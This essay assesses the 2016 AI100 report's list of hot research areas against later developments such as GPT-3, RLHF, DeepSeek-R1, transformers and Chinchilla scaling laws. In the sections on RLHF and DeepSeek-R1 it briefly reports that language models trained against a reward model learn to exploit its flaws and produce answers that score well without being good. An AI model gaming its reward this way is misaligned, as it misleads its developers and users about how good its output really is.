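# The 2016 AI100 report's list of hot research areas, checked against later progress

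## What the 2016 report listed and how the list can be checked

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford University project that recruits a new panel of researchers every five years to assess the state of AI and its effects on society. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), is mostly about daily life, including cars, hospitals, schools and jobs. Four pages near the front, under the heading "AI Research Trends", describe eleven research areas that the panel called "hot". Comparing those pages with what happened over the next ten years shows how far ahead a group of well-placed experts could see in their own field shortly before it changed a great deal.

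### The project and its first panel

The idea came from Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher. As president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), he had convened a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008–09. Its questions proved too large for one study, so he proposed a century of studies, and Stanford accepted in 2014. GeekWire reported that a gift from Horvitz and his wife Mary pays for the work. According to the slides of a talk by Horvitz (2016), *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, the endowment will last "as long as Stanford exists". The slides also summarise the 2008–09 panel's short-term conclusions, one of which was to be ready for a jump in the competence of machine learning.

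*A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018), an article in *Communications of the ACM* by two of the people in charge, describes how the first report came about. The standing committee, which oversees AI100, had expected to have several years to shape the project, but within months public interest in AI had grown so fast that the committee shortened the schedule. It recruited Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, as chair, and worked with him to find sixteen more members, who were AI researchers from universities and companies and scholars of law, political science, policy and economics. The panel began in mid-autumn 2015. It brainstormed online, drafted sections in one full day at a conference in February 2016, revised them, and met again in July to agree on the main messages. The report was published on 1 September.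 The work took about a year, and the research list was a small part of it.

The committee had asked for possible advances over fifteen years and their influence on daily life in a typical North American city. The panel chose eight domains (transport, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety, employment and entertainment) and left out military uses. It treated AI as a collection of specialised tools: "Each application requires years of focused research and a careful, unique construction." Grosz and Stone repeated that sentence two years later and added that a general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". They also explain that the panel deliberately gave little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. That is reasonable when writing for the public, but it pulls a research list towards what most of the field already agrees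 on.

According to Grosz and Stone, the *New York Times* and the BBC covered the report, it helped shape a series of White House workshops, and Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak at the announcement of a national AI strategy in February 2017. Some readers objected that the panel drew on too few regions and disciplines. Grosz and Stone accept this criticism and attribute the problem to the short schedule.

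### A few terms

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before it and passes on the result. A parameter is an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. To train a network, researchers feed it examples (the training data), measure its error, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate those shifts, working backwards from the output layer. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers.

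Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. A benchmark is a fixed test on which researchers compare systems. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the best-known benchmark in computer vision when the panel wrote. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it can write whole answers by predicting one piece after another. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that developers improved general-purpose AI in recent years mostly by "scaling", or putting more resources into training. More recently, they have also let trained models use more computation on each problem.

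### The eleven areas

The panel gave the areas in this order, without ranking them.

| Hot area | What the panel meant by it |
|---|---|
| Large-scale machine learning | Making learning algorithms work on extremely large data sets, for instance in a single pass over the data |
| Deep learning | Training many-layered neural networks, above all to recognise things in images and video |
| Reinforcement learning | Learning sequences of decisions from experience |
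| Robotics | Training robots to handle objects and to deal with people and changing surroundings |
| Computer vision | Machine perception of images and video, with automatic captioning as a current focus |
| Natural language processing | Speech recognition, translation and, increasingly, dialogue |
| Collaborative systems | Autonomous systems that work with people and with each other |
| Crowdsourcing and human computation | Calling on people for the parts of a problem that computers do badly |
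| Algorithmic game theory and computational social choice | Systems whose participants have conflicting interests: incentive design, voting rules, prediction markets |
| Internet of Things | Linking appliances, vehicles, buildings and cameras so that they share sensor data |
| Neuromorphic computing | Hardware modelled on biological neurons, often without the usual separation of memory and processor |

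The list appears twice in the report, briefly in the Overview and at greater length in "AI Research Trends", and the two versions do not always agree. The clearest case is reinforcement learning, which the panel described in the Overview as "now seeing some practical, real-world successes". In the longer entry, it wrote that the methods "have not found great success in practice", mainly because of problems with representation and scaling, and that deep learning had lately given them a "shot in the arm". Both statements can be true, since the first covers only the year or two before the report and the second covers several decades. But the only success named in the longer entry is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which most people would not call a practical application.

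The two versions also differ in smaller ways. The Overview credits computers with doing "some vision tasks better than people", while the longer entry narrows this to some "(narrowly defined) visual classification tasks". The Overview also defines neuromorphic computing without mentioning the panel's doubts about it. Where the versions conflict, the longer one is better to judge because it includes the panel's reasons.

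The panel prefaced the longer list by saying it was meant only to record which areas were drawing the most attention at the time, "by one metric or another". It cautioned that these areas were not necessarily more important or valuable than others, that some had been less popular in the past, and that other areas would probably re-emerge. The panel did not name the metric or give paper counts, funding figures or survey results, so even the claim that these eleven areas led in attention rests on the members' own sense of the field.

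Some panel members worked in areas on the report's list, which has entries for collaboration, crowdsourcing, game theory and robotics. Stone's research interests include planning, machine learning, systems of many interacting agents, robotics and e-commerce, according to his University of Texas at Austin biography. Kevin Leyton-Brown works on game theory and auction design, according to *Kevin Leyton-Brown*, a profile from the Canadian computer science association CS-Can/Info-Can. Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research works on teamwork between people and computers, and Crowdsourcing Week's *Ece Kamar* mentions her interest in combining machine and human intelligence. Rodney Brooks came from the company Rethink Robotics. No panel member gave DeepMind as an affiliation, although its AlphaGo is the most striking result in the list.

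The evidence is too thin to conclude that the members listed their own subjects. Planning is a research interest of both Stone and Kamar, yet the panel put it among the fields that were losing attention. The panel's charge could also explain part of the list, since connected devices and robots are an obvious choice for a report about cities. Settling the question would require comparing the entries with figures on papers or funding from 2015.

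AI100 has revisited the first report once. When its standing committee set up the second panel, which wrote *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), it asked the members to indicate what had changed since 2016 and what had not. The members added notes to the online text as hover text and links, and AI100 hosts a version of the research section as *AI Research Trends (Annotated)*, with the same eleven entries and disclaimer. *Annotations on the 2016 Report* (Littman, Ajunwa and Berger, 2021) summarizes the notes and compares the two reports on geopolitics, military uses, ethics and actual harms, but it contains no verdict on any of the hot areas.

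### Description and forecast

Most of what the panel wrote about the eleven areas describes the field as it was in 2016, so later progress cannot prove it wrong. Six of the longer entries contain no sentence about the future: large-scale machine learning, deep learning, computer vision, collaborative systems, crowdsourcing, and game theory. Only a handful of sentences in the other five entries and the closing paragraphs can be tested as forecasts.

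The panel's boldest prediction, though hedged, was about neuromorphic hardware. It wrote that neuromorphic computers had "not yet clearly demonstrated big wins" but might become commonplace in the near future, even if only as additions to ordinary machines. Deep learning had already made a splash, the panel wrote, and "a larger wave may hit" once neural networks ran on dedicated neuromorphic hardware instead of being simulated on standard computers.

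The report said that deep learning had barely affected robotics because large labelled data sets are much harder to collect for robots than for images. Reinforcement learning needs no labels, so it "may help bridge this gap", provided that a robot can try things out without harming itself or others. Better machine perception would remain essential. In its entry on reinforcement learning, the report also predicted that the technique "will help AI to advance more deeply" into learning and carrying out actions in the real world.

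The panel described a shift already under way in language research, towards systems that can hold a dialogue and "not just react to stylized requests". This is a remark about 2016, but it gives a direction that can be checked against later work. In the Overview, the panel also put real-time translation between people "on the near horizon". It suggested that AI could help with the many incompatible communication protocols of connected devices.

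The closing paragraphs contain the only forecasts about AI research as a whole. The panel expected that over the next fifteen years research would focus more on "human-aware" systems, which model the people they interact with and are designed for them. It also expected growth in object recognition, in robots that are safe around people and in products built on data. Finally, it expected some traditional forms of AI to return as practitioners came to see "the inevitable limitations of purely end-to-end deep learning approaches", in which one network learns the whole path from raw input to final output. This last forecast is the most open to being proved wrong, because it went against the prevailing view and the panel gave a cause that later events could support or contradict.

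Despite the disclaimer, it is fair to grade the report's forward-looking sentences. In the preface, the standing committee hoped that the report would be "useful for both its failures and successes in accurately predicting" the course of AI. The university's announcement, Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030* (2016), described the panel as looking ahead "to forecast" the effects of AI. The report's intended readers also included researchers and funders, and the committee offered it in the preface to help them set priorities. It would be unfair, though, to mark the panel down merely because an area has cooled since 2016, because the panel never promised that its areas would stay hot.

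Hedged predictions are harder to check, because a sentence like "it is possible that X will become commonplace" is consistent with any outcome. The sensible course is to ask what a reader in 2016 would have expected from it, and compare that with what happened.

### Three questions, and why hits are cheap

The check of each area consists of three questions:

- Contribution: did the area contribute to the main advances in AI by 2026?
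- Direction: did the panel's statement about where the area was heading hold? Where an entry contains no forecast, the direction of current work stands in for one, with less weight.
- Method: was the method that proved decisive within what the panel described?

The contribution question needs an outside view of what the main advances were, or the answer will depend on who is asking. The third AI100 report, from November 2026, provides that view. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's main findings. Generative AI built with ever more data and compute comes first, followed by a turn to reasoning and to computation at answer time. The findings also include AI's effects on software, mathematics and science.

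The method question keeps the panel from getting credit for work that matches a listed area only in name. For example, a chip designed for neural networks that still keeps memory and processor apart would not count as progress in neuromorphic computing, even though it is an advance in AI hardware. The panel described alternatives to that separation, so the chip would belong to the standard design that neuromorphic machines were supposed to supplement.

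If the only test were whether the listed areas contributed to later progress, the list would almost certainly pass. Three of its eleven headings are machine learning itself, and together with vision, language and robotics they cover almost every result in modern AI. The headings also overlap. Deep learning is a method used in the field of vision, for example, so one success can count under both. AlphaGo already counted under both deep learning and reinforcement learning when the report came out.

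Including an area that later made little progress also did not count against the panel, because the list had no ranks or probabilities. A funder who took the list literally and split a budget evenly would have spent as much on neuromorphic chips as on deep learning. An advance could fall outside the list only if it came from something that had no name in 2016 or from one of the fields that the panel described as losing attention: theorem proving, logic-based reasoning, planning, physics-based models in vision and robotics, and Bayesian methods, which reason with explicit probabilities. The panel expected some of these older approaches to come back, so even an advance from those fields would not have fully contradicted the report.

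The bar for contribution is so low that meeting it is, by itself, only weak evidence that the panel was right, though failing to meet it is informative. The panel could more easily have been wrong about direction and method.

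## Machine learning, vision, language and reinforcement learning: what the panel said and what followed

Large-scale machine learning, deep learning, computer vision, natural language processing and reinforcement learning all contributed to the main advances of the decade. Developers make today's language models and image generators by training deep networks on very large data sets, and they improve many of the language models further with reinforcement learning. The panel's record is much more uneven on the direction these areas would take and the methods they would use.

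### Large-scale machine learning

The panel considered the basic problems of machine learning well understood. It thought the main work left was to make existing algorithms work on extremely large data sets. Older methods could make several passes over the data, while modern ones "are designed to make only a single pass". Sometimes only "sublinear" methods, which look at a fraction of the data, would work.

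This turned out to be a fair description of how OpenAI trained GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020. OpenAI's paper on it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), lists the number of passes over each source. Training covered 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI had 410 billion tokens of filtered web pages and used 44% of them. It went through Wikipedia 3.4 times because it sampled the sources it considered better more often, accepting a little memorisation in return. About two thirds of the training examples came from sources that OpenAI did not use in full.

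The panel's description leaves out model size. OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The error fell smoothly as model size and training compute grew. With a few solved examples in the prompt, the largest model reached 86.4% accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. That was 18 points above the previous record, while the same examples made the smallest model less accurate. A funder who followed the panel's entry would have paid for algorithms that process data efficiently, and would have had no reason to pay for a model a thousand times larger.

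Training in a single pass is becoming less common too. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the amount of text on the web grows roughly linearly while the compute used for training grows exponentially. The panel worried about having too much data for the available computers, but developers increasingly have the opposite problem, so they repeat data. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared models trained on repeated text with models trained on fresh text and found that a token in the second pass was worth 87 to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Earlier work, which *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises, had found that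 about four passes over the same data worked almost as well as fresh data, and that the gains ran out at around 40.

These experiments used small models, and the results may not hold for the largest ones. Chai and Xiong found that, with a fixed body of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Still, the trend is clearly back towards several passes over the data. The panel was right about the direction for some years but is now becoming wrong. It described half of the method that worked, using large data sets, but missed the growth in model size.

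### Deep learning and computer vision

The panel wrote about deep learning mainly as a technique for vision. Its entry centres on convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of parameters at every position in an image, so a detector for an edge or an eye works anywhere in it. According to the entry on computer vision, most researchers had classified images with support vector machines until a few years earlier. This older method looks for the best boundary between categories. Graphics chips, large data sets from the internet and better neural network algorithms then brought dramatic gains on benchmarks such as ImageNet.

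ImageNet no longer separates good systems from bad ones. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of measurements, the best systems now match or exceed the human baseline on it. The panel named captioning, in which a system writes a sentence about a picture, as the focus of research at the time. That work led to models that accept pictures and text together and answer the user's questions about them. MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with diagrams, charts and tables, tests this ability. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 88.2% on it in February 2026, against 88.6% for the best human expert.

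Neither entry mentions the reverse task, making a picture or video from a description, although the Overview's paragraph on entertainment refers to 3D scenes generated from text. Generation has since become a large part of the field, and it may also be a route to general vision. In a 2025 study described by Stanford HAI, Google DeepMind researchers gave their video generator Veo 3 an image and a written instruction, and examined more than 18,000 of the resulting videos. The model could find the edges of objects, simulate buoyancy and solve mazes without having been trained for those tasks, though specialised models still did better on most of them. Veo 3 also had the top score on VBench-2.0, which rates generated videos on qualities such as physics and common sense, but that score was only 66.7%.

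Progress in understanding images is uneven as well. In March 2026 the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, read about half the clocks correctly, compared with about 90% for people. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours. These results fit the panel's caution in 2016, when it credited computers with beating people only at some "narrowly defined" tasks.

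The panel was right that deep learning was "making significant inroads" into speech and language, but too modest, because deep learning went on to have its largest effect in language. It was also right about the general method, many-layered networks trained by backpropagation, but wrong to put convolutional networks at the centre, because most general models now use the transformer, a design from 2017. In computer vision, captioning was a good sign of where image understanding was heading, but not of how image generation would develop. The causes of progress that the panel listed for computer vision (chips, internet data and better algorithms) have held up better than its emphasis on convolutional networks.

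### Natural language processing

The panel's remark that language research was shifting towards dialogue is the most accurate statement about direction in the five entries. People now usually operate language models through conversation, and often compare them that way too. On the public site Arena, for example, visitors give the same prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. The Overview also predicted real-time translation, which is now an ordinary feature of phones.

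The panel was less accurate about how people would use language systems. It called natural language processing "another very active area of machine perception" and thought it was quickly becoming a commodity for widely spoken languages. Perception means turning a signal into a description of it, which fits speech recognition well but not what people later wanted from language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, sorted the prompts that OpenAI's customers had sent to an early model. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, while classification and question answering, the tasks closest to perception, made up about 18%.

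Researchers had a similar blind spot. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public language data sets concentrate on tasks that can be graded automatically, such as classification. They trained versions of GPT-3 on two large collections of these data sets, FLAN and T0, and compared them with a version trained on people's judgements of answers to customers' prompts. Raters preferred the version trained on human judgements 78% of the time against the FLAN version and 79% against the T0 version. The panel's entry reflects a field in which researchers mostly measured progress by how well systems recognised and labelled text.

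The entry names no method for achieving dialogue, so it can't be graded on the third question. A reader in 2016 would have expected voice assistants to understand more of what people said, but probably not to write software.

### Reinforcement learning: AlphaGo and AlphaZero

The panel cited AlphaGo as its example of success in reinforcement learning. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind first trained it on a database of expert games, then improved it by having it play against itself.

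DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, learned Go from self-play alone, without human games, and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The resulting program, AlphaZero, starts from random play with no knowledge of a game except its rules.

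AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, v. A tree search uses both to explore promising continuations and returns better move probabilities, **π**. The program picks moves for both sides from **π** until the game ends with a result z of −1, 0 or +1. Training reduces (z − v)² − **π** · log **p**, plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term pulls the estimate towards the real result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to learn from.

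AlphaZero passed Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, though DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that one approach could be both general and strong. The algorithm was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

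Games suit reinforcement learning unusually well because practice requires only computer time and every game ends with an undisputed score. But no rule can score a language model's explanation of the moon landing to a child.

### Rewards from people's comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this by learning the score from people. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI then applied it to GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next token on a web page and so did not reliably do what users asked. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained the InstructGPT models in three steps.

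1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. Each ranking yields many pairs, from 6 for four answers to 36 for nine. OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a number. For a pair with a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, training reduces −log σ(r(w) − r(l)), where r is the number and σ turns the difference into a probability that a person would prefer w.
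3. The language model answered some 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the language model to raise the scores. OpenAI subtracted a penalty when the model drifted too far from the one produced in the first step. Without such a limit, a model tends to find answers that score well and are not actually good.

The contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's (21% against 41%).

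The comparison with the much larger model measured which answers raters preferred on customers' prompts, so it does not show that the small model knew more. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the improvement, because imitating the contractors' answers had already made the model clearly better before the reward model was used. The preferences came from a small group who agreed with each other about 73% of the time, though a second group, whose judgements OpenAI had not used in training, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did.

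RLHF fits the panel's description only loosely. The panel defined reinforcement learning as "experience-driven sequential decision-making", in which each action changes the situation for the next. In InstructGPT's training, each episode consisted of one prompt, one answer and one reward. The first very widespread use of reinforcement learning was to make a text generator more helpful, which the panel's entry gave no reason to expect.

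### Rewards from checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so training doesn't need a model of human preferences. The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, whose training used no human-written solutions after the general training on text.

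For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, each giving its reasoning and then the result. A program checked the result against the known solution, or ran the code against tests, and gave one reward for a correct answer and another for following the format. DeepSeek then subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all follow the format, each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing about accuracy from that question.

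R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem. The answers also grew longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. The model increasingly checked its steps and tried alternatives. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reviewing its work.

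R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make the final R1, DeepSeek alternated between imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning, and brought back reward models for general requests. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because with more steps the model began to exploit flaws in the reward model. Guo and colleagues say the main limit of the approach is that it needs a reliable check, which tasks like writing lack. R1 improved little on the previous model at software engineering because the tests took too long to run for large-scale training.

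This is close to the method the panel described for AlphaGo, which was to start with what people have produced and then improve by trial and reward. AlphaZero made the first step look unnecessary, but R1-Zero still depended on it. DeepSeek dropped the human-written solutions but kept a starting model that had learned from an enormous amount of human text, and Guo and colleagues credit that model with much of the potential for reasoning. The panel also seems, in retrospect, to have been right to blame reinforcement learning's weak practical record partly on representation, meaning how to describe a situation to the program. If that was the obstacle, reinforcement learning had been missing a model that already represents language and mathematics well, although the panel did not foresee where that model would come from.

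### Reasoning models and action in the real world

Reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering, have become standard. Stanford HAI found in early 2026 that versions with a "thinking" mode tended to rank above those without one on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, though only about four points separated the top fifteen. A stronger sign that this approach helps is Google's Gemini Deep Think, which reached the gold medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, working in ordinary language within the time limit for human contestants.

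It is harder to say how much of this comes from reinforcement learning, because the companies with the most capable models disclose little about their training. That is one reason DeepSeek's publication mattered. A researcher interviewed for Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called R1 "quite influential" for other work on reinforcement learning in 2025.

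The panel's remaining forecast was that reinforcement learning would carry AI further into real-world action. AI systems now act on computers. On OSWorld, which sets tasks in real desktop software, the best systems' success rate rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance, in the year covered by the AI Index. Reinforcement learning suits these tasks because their completion can be checked, but the benchmark scores alone do not show how much it contributed. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, but DeepSeek expected to fix that with more reinforcement learning.

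A reader in 2016 would have taken "the real world" to mean the physical world, especially as the panel's entry on robotics proposed the same technique for training robots. Results in robotics are much weaker. According to the same AI Index, robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks. The panel correctly predicted that reinforcement learning would leave the laboratory and that deep learning would make this possible. But the technique had its largest effect on what language models write, and the actions it has helped with so far are mostly on a screen.

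## What the list left out: transformers, pretraining and scaling

The list of hot areas rested on the premise, stated in the Overview, that no "general purpose" AI existed and that each application takes years of research and "a careful, unique construction". The first claim was true in 2016. The second described most systems of the time fairly well, but AI100's panel put no time limit on it. The panel used the premise to explain why progress was uneven across its eight domains. It thought that self-driving cars might enter daily life suddenly enough to surprise the public, but it expected AI technology in general to improve in a "continual, incremental way" rather than deliver a life-changing product "as a bolt from the blue".

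Ten years later, one language model can translate, write software and summarise contracts, and users switch between these tasks by typing a different instruction. Michael Wooldridge, the Oxford professor who chaired the 2026 panel, said that general-purpose tools had gone from speculation to "an everyday reality" since 2021 (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The change came from a new network design, a way to learn from unlabelled text, and the finding that models improve predictably as they get larger.

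### The transformer

Until 2017, most neural networks for language were recurrent. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a running summary after each word. Details from early in a long text tend to fade from the summary. Training is also slow because each update depends on the one before, so a text of 1,000 words takes 1,000 successive steps, however many processors are available.

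Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the running summary. Their design, the transformer, lets every token draw directly on every other token through an operation called attention:

1. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds a signal for the token's position, because attention by itself ignores word order.
2. It multiplies each vector by three tables of learned parameters to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what information would help to interpret the token, the key encodes what kind of information the token carries, and the value is that information.
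3. It compares a token's query with every key by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A higher score means a better match. It then divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key. Long vectors tend to produce very large scores, which would put almost all the weight on one token and make training stall.
4. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
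5. The token's new vector is the average of all the values, using these weights.

Take the sentence "The cup fell off the table and it broke". Suppose that the query for "it" scores 2 against "cup", 1 against "table" and 0 against "fell", and leave out the other words. Softmax gives weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The new vector for "it" then consists mostly of information from "cup", which later layers can use. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the whole operation is

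softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

A transformer performs several of these operations side by side in each layer, with different learned parameters, and stacks many layers.

The rows of this formula don't depend on one another, so a graphics chip can compute them all at once. Training a model to predict the next token works the same way. The whole training text is available from the start, so the network can make its predictions for every position at once, with a mask that hides the tokens that come later. The model has to go token by token only when it writes text after training. The drawback of the formula is that the number of scores grows with the square of the length, so 1,000 tokens need a million scores and 2,000 need four million.

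Vaswani and colleagues presented the transformer mainly as a better translation system. It beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than two points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, after three and a half days of training on eight graphics chips. They planned to try images, audio and video next. The paper did not suggest that one trained model would soon do many unrelated jobs.

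### Pretraining

The panel thought that deep learning depended on labelled data and that robotics lagged behind mainly because such data was scarce. Predicting the next token needs no labels, because the text itself contains the answer. Training lowers −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. To predict well across the whole web, a model has to learn grammar and many facts, and it helps to be able to follow an argument or a calculation to its end.

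In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI applied this to a transformer with 117 million parameters. They trained it on about 7,000 books and then briefly on labelled examples of each task. It beat the best existing systems on 9 of 12 tasks. Most of the training was now shared across tasks, but each task still needed its own labelled data and its own adjusted copy of the model.

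GPT-3 removed that last step in 2020. A user could put a few English words and their French translations in the prompt, followed by another English word, and the most likely continuation was its translation. The model's parameters did not change. OpenAI tested GPT-3 on arithmetic in the same way, though nobody had built an adding program into it. It got 100% of two-digit sums right and 80% of three-digit sums, but only about 10% of five-digit sums. A smaller version, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of the two-digit sums right.

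GPT-3 was a general-purpose model with very uneven abilities. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. For the tasks it could do, however, a prompt that took a minute to type replaced the years of research that the panel had assumed were necessary. RLHF later made such models easier to use because people could state a request directly instead of phrasing it as text to be continued.

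### Scaling laws

OpenAI had reason to expect that a model as large as GPT-3 would be worth its cost. Four months earlier, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had shown that a language model's error falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow. With enough data, the error is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the model's size cuts the error by about 5%. This gain is small, but some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could train cheap models to estimate how good an expensive one would be.

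The same work gave advice on how to spend a budget. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 fits that advice, but the advice turned out to be wrong. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that model and data should grow at about the same rate. One of their three methods was to fit a formula for the error L:

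L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because language is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the third is the error added by limited data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, because each token requires a multiplication and an addition per parameter to make the prediction, and about four more operations per parameter to work out the corrections.

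To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has fewer than half of GPT-3's parameters. The last two rows are calculated from the formula, not measured.

| | GPT-3 | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 175 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 20 |
| Compute (6ND) | 3.15 × 10²³ | 5.88 × 10²³ |
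| Error, original fit | 2.002 | 1.937 |
| Error, corrected fit | 2.009 | 1.974 |

Under the original fit, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its error by about 0.02 relative to GPT-3, and its extra data lowers it by about 0.09. Chinchilla also used almost twice as much compute, so the comparison is not quite fair. But at 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3's compute budget could have trained a 51-billion-parameter model on about a trillion tokens. The formula gives that model an error of 1.96, so most of the improvement comes from the better balance between size and data. DeepMind also compared Chinchilla with its earlier model Gopher, which used roughly the same compute but had four times as many parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher.

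The corrected numbers come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed the data from one of DeepMind's graphs. It found that the published formula fitted those data poorly and that its stated margins of error were far too narrow. The new fit is 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. It supports the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, but it halves Chinchilla's predicted lead over GPT-3. It also predicts that an infinitely large model trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would do slightly better than Chinchilla, whereas the original formula predicted that it would do no better. Scaling laws are good enough for planning, but they are curves fitted to experiments, and errors in the fit can change important conclusions.

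### What the panel could have known

The transformer came out nine months after the report, so the report could not have listed it. Some of the ideas behind it had already been published. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) added attention to a recurrent translation system, which let the system reweigh all the words of the source sentence for each word it produced. Google began using a system of this kind in its translation service in September 2016, the month the report came out.

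Pretraining was not new either. Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, trained recurrent networks first on unlabelled text and then on labelled film reviews. The error rate in telling good reviews from bad ones fell from 13.5% to about 7%. Vision researchers already commonly reused trained networks. Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, added a simple classifier to a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs and found that it rivalled or beat systems that specialists had tuned for other visual tasks. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the "unique construction" premise, because it came from the field that the panel considered most transformed by deep learning.

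There were also signs that larger models and more training data improved results. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) reported that their best language models were the largest they could fit in a graphics chip's memory. On a standard collection of news text, they reduced perplexity from 51 to 30. (A perplexity of 30 means that predicting the next word is roughly as uncertain as choosing among 30 equally likely words.) In *Deep Speech 2*, published nine months before the report, Amodei, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2015) at the Chinese company Baidu found that every tenfold increase in training data cut a speech recogniser's errors by about 40%, a pattern that would now be called a scaling law.

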